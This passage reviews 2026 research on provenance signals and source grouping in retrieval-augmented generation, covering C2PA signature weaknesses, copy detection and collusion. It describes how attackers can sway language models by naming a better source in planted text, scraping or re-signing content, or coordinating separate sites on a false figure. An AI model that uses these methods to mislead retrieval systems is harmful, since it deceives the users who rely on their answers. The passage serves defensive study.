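A C2PA signature is weaker proof of an image's origin than it sounds. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found that they could replace an image's timestamp without C2PA's checking tools detecting the change, because nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp. They also describe how a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but Adobe's checking tool still reported the signature as valid. Another tool reported it as invalid, and neither reported the revocation. Genuine signatures can also fail the check.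 An image from a pilot programme in Arizona passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file.

A copyist can also replace a manifest with one containing different claims, as *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) notes. The scraper could sign the pool article as its own work, and the signature would correctly show that the scraper had signed it.

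These signals are better at showing that two pages share a source than that they are independent. Two pages that carry the newspaper's signature belong in one group, but pages with different signatures or none may still share a source that nobody recorded. An attacker will leave out any signal that would reveal the connection.

Systems should also keep information about a page's source separate from the page's text. Kawada and Kellis found that a claimed source changed how much weight language models gave to evidence, even when the claim was unverified. Anyone who controls the text can therefore give it more weight by naming a better source in it.

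### Retrieval systems that use these signals

Several designs from 2026 check the origin of documents after retrieval and before the model answers. *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) looks for relationships between a page and its subject, such as a product comparison written by the seller. It then passes the page on, adds context, excludes it or sends it for review. This could catch the builder who calls the pool unsafe, if the system can find out who runs the site. The study measured how well the system sorts pages, but not whether the answers improve.

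*Split the Labor* (2026) groups sources that have the same author or descend from the same document. It then discounts each group with the formula for the effective number of sources, so four sources with a correlation of 0.8 count as 1.2. The paper does not test the grouping rule.

According to Liu and colleagues, Irwan Rahadi's position paper *Counting copies as evidence* proposes estimating a graph of which documents derive from which, then reporting an effective number of independent sources and discounting clusters of copies. The system *Consensus Is Not Evidence* handles searches that return some of the same documents and combines the results outside the language model, according to a comparison by Shao and colleagues.

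These are research designs, and the published tests mostly supply the groups in advance or use invented documents. Liu and colleagues did try to recover the groups in their marketing texts. An embedding model found all of them, while exact matching and MinHash found none. However, the texts followed deliberate templates, which made the groups easier to find than they would be on the web.

### Does merging silence true minority reports?

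One objection to grouping is that it could suppress a true story that few people have reported independently. If one newspaper uncovers a scandal and 30 others reprint its story, grouping counts the 31 pages as one source. Two rival outlets that separately repeat an official denial could then outvote the original story.

Wrong merges make this worse because they reduce the weight given to reporters who did their own work. On real articles, Metales and colleagues' detectors wrongly merged 12 of 1,038 independent chains. In the simulation, raising the rate of wrong merges from 5 to 30 percent lowered phi4's acceptance of true claims from 49 to 42 percent.

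But grouping can also protect a minority source from being outvoted. If a system recognises the four pages with the old pool figure as one source and keeps the newspaper's correction separate, the count changes from four against one to one against one, and the system can then use the editor's note to choose between the figures.

The harm comes mainly from what a system does after grouping reports into chains. With phi4, showing one report per chain lost 1 percentage point of true claims when 20 percent of them had a single source, and 2.6 points when 80 percent did. The rule requiring two chains rejected all of those single-source claims. Passage voting has a similar weakness. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes most documents agree with one another, and that it otherwise favours the view of the highest-ranked documents. The method could therefore reject a true report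 from a small site with or without such a majority.

A safer design would keep every group in the prompt, however small, and let the model state in its answer that a claim comes from one newspaper. The resident could then judge that newspaper's record or call the council. This depends on the model treating "one source" as a description and not as a warning, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to do so. Weighting sources by accuracy would also help a reliable newspaper that is alone in reporting a claim, but it gives an attacker a reason to build a good record first. In the simulation by Dong and colleagues, four sites were enough to overturn a true value when the site they mostly copied from was right about everything else.

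### Collusion

None of these methods solves collusion. When people at two websites agree on a made-up cost for the pool and write separate articles, even a perfect copy detector counts the articles as two independent sources.

In the test on real articles, Metales and colleagues' detectors merged only 5 of 513 colluding pairs, so phi4 accepted almost as many of the pairs' lies as before. Llama 3.2 accepted the same share of the lies but fewer true claims, so lies rose from 23 to 30 percent of everything it accepted.

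Merging reports more aggressively helps a little. When the simulated detector wrongly merged 30 percent of separate chains, phi4 accepted 48 percent of the lies from colluding sources instead of 58 percent, but its acceptance of true claims also fell by the seven points already mentioned.

Sites that collude repeatedly may be detectable, because each invented figure they share is another shared error. Once other reports have shown that several of those figures are false, the calculation by Dong and colleagues would treat the two sites as dependent, even if they never copied a sentence. An ownership record or a payment from the same client could also connect them. Two sites that coordinate on a single claim leave no such pattern, and if nobody else has reported the cost of the pool, there is no evidence that their figure is wrong.
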